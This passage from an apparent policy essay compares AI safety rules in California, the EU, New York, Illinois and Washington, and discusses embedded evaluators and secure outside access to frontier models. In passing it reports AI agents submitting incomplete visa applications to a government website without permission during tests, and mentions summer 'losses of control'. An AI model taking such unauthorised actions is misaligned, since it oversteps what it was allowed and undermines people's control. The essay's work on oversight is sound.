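Newsom has since moved towards the earlier bill. On 18 September 2026 he asked state agencies how to require AI companies to have outside evaluators and independent verification of their frameworks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also asked how to extend incident reporting to losses of control like those of the summer. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published its recommendations on 18 November. These are proposals that legislators would have to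 turn into law.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends SB 53 as a first step that generates evidence for later rules, but calls for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. One of its writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, so people on both sides of the reporting system helped shape the advice. The argument about evidence is reasonable, but it requires the law to collect some, and in 2026 the state learned about the most important incident from OpenAI's public disclosure.

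### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific than SB 53 about who may access model weights. Signatories commit to giving access only to people and software that need it, and to auditing that access at least every six months. They also commit to background checks on employees and contractors who could access unreleased weights. Their security goals must cover insider threats, whereas Anthropic's 2025 standard left out the employees with the most access. A signatory may use different measures if those measures protect the weights equally well.

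The code's signatories also assign responsibility for managing serious risks at each level of the company, and promise not to retaliate against staff who report concerns about those risks to the authorities. They report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it, even if nobody has been hurt. Europe's rule is much better than California's for insider theft, because by the time a stolen model injures someone, it is too late to contain the copy.

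New York's RAISE Act will require labs to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. LawAI notes that it covers contractors and protects people who report a serious danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. A contract red-teamer who reports a reckless test may therefore be better protected in New York than in California.

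Starting in 2028, Illinois will require audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the Illinois law with those of California and New York because all three combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. For internal access control, the audits could be the most valuable addition, but only if auditors test how the controls work, for example by sampling approvals, instead of just reading the policy.

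### What is in force, and who enforces it

As of late November 2026, SB 53 is in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers under the Act since August 2026.

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The Attorney General's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said the law required little more than adopting a safety plan of the company's choice and being honest about it. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue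 for any company large enough to be fined, so bad publicity probably deters labs more than the fine does.

Attorney General Rob Bonta is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico story, lists consumer protection, data security and privacy among the laws he is watching. It also mentions binding security commitments that OpenAI made in a 2025 agreement with Bonta, when he cleared the company's restructuring. That agreement may give him more grounds to act than SB 53, because the state has already said the attack wasn't reportable.

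Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Much of what the state receives is confidential, so outsiders can't tell either. The first annual summaries should help a little, but they will contain only aggregated information.

### Promises in Washington

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In late September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the principles "morally binding", according to MeriTalk (2026), but signing was voluntary. Together, these measures could serve many of the functions of internal audit, but the accord will achieve little if executives choose the auditor and see the findings before the board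 does.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal officials that has until 1 February 2027 to recommend how to oversee the technology. MeriTalk reports that Scott Kupor, its vice chair, has suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while the government keeps the power to check their work and enforce the rules. This would be better than the accord alone, because a government check would give auditors and directors a reason to take the audit seriously.

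Jay Clayton, who heads the group, wants a prompt and comprehensive system for reporting incidents and is considering making it mandatory. One incident he cited was Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He said a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, however autonomous the product is.

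Nobody was hurt by the visa applications, so they would not have been reportable under SB 53's injury-based definitions. They were still worth reporting, because an agent that can submit forms to a government website without permission might do something worse next time. But requiring a full report on every mishap could overwhelm officials with paperwork. Aviation offers a useful model. American pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which is separate from the regulator, and the regulator normally waives penalties for honest mistakes reported this way. A similar system for labs could take reports directly from staff, including contractors, before anyone had to decide whether an incident met a legal threshold.

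### Evaluators with an employee's access

Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a lab. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says they will have access comparable to an employee's, so that they can observe training, talk to staff and see how the company builds and deploys its models. This could let outsiders learn about employees' concerns more directly. An evaluator who eats lunch with the on-call engineers may hear about a strange message board weeks before a formal report reaches a director. Staff would need written permission to speak freely, because their confidentiality agreements would otherwise still restrict what they could say.

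Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Another group of evaluators objected in an open letter, saying that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the lab it assesses.

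Accenture can supply far more staff than a small nonprofit, and companies routinely pay the accountants who audit them. But the history of accounting supports the objection. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its books and slightly more for other services. Enron's collapse the next year led Congress to ban auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit. Accenture's evaluators may do honest work, but an employee deciding whether to confide in them has to wonder how much the partnership is worth to Accenture.

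Anthropic is also discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. That would remove the conflict of interest over payment but might leave the company with influence over what the public reads. METR recently assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. It took no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. METR approved the final text and disclosed that the summary didn't cover the model's alignment, meaning whether it follows its intended goals and limits.

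Who decides what an investigation covers matters at least as much as who controls the wording of its report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the outside report on the Hugging Face attack was good but contained little about OpenAI's organisational failures, which lay outside its agreed scope. An embedded evaluator could miss the same kind of failures if the lab decides which meetings she attends. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, so there is still time to write better terms. A lab could agree in advance that evaluators choose their own questions, and that it may remove trade secrets from a report but not criticism.

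### Do outside inspectors become new insiders?

Labs object that every evaluator they admit is another person who could steal a model, leak a method or lose a password. The objection is reasonable, since the usual advice for protecting weights is to give fewer people access to them. If each person with full access had a one-in-a-thousand chance of abusing it in a given year, adding ten evaluators to a group of 50 would raise the yearly chance of at least one abuse from 4.9% to 5.8%. That increase is modest, but evaluators may also work for several labs at once, so a spy who got a job as an evaluator could reach more than one company's secrets.

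In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to make this risk manageable. They wrote the report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in total, including some from the labs. Their recommendation to control outside access instead of refusing it is notable because Google supported the project.

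They distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only question a model and read its answers. With grey-box access, she also sees some of its internal workings and may be able to train it further. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and detailed documents about how the lab developed the model. Each successive level allows a more thorough evaluation but creates more risk. They identify seven categories of risk, including theft, stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended.

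The proposed remedies apply least privilege and other familiar controls to evaluators. Each control is technical, procedural or contractual, and is the responsibility of the lab, the evaluator or both. Assigning responsibility clearly would have helped Anthropic and Irregular, which may each have thought the other had checked whether a test environment was offline. That incident suggests labs should worry about mistakes by outside partners as well as theft.

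Hurel and colleagues note that access policies vary greatly and that some labs give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. Signatories of the EU code promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but the code doesn't define appropriate access. A lab worried about security can therefore read the promise narrowly and still claim to have kept it.

The RUSI framework mainly concerns access to models. An investigator who wants to know how staff handled a warning needs their messages, the audit logs and interviews, but not the model weights. The labs' strongest objection therefore hardly applies to the questions outsiders have learned least about.

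Messages and logs are still sensitive because researchers discuss their methods in them. But a lab can let an investigator read them on its own computers, in its own building and for a fixed period, while recording every file she opens. OpenAI did something similar for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. If the lab alone controls the access record, it could use the record to identify employees who had talked to her, so the record should not include staff interviews.

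Managers could use such limits to hide embarrassing records, as they could with internal auditors. A reasonable protection would be to publish, with each report, the number of requests the lab refused and the general kind of record each concerned. This would show readers where the investigation had to stop while revealing almost nothing useful to a thief.
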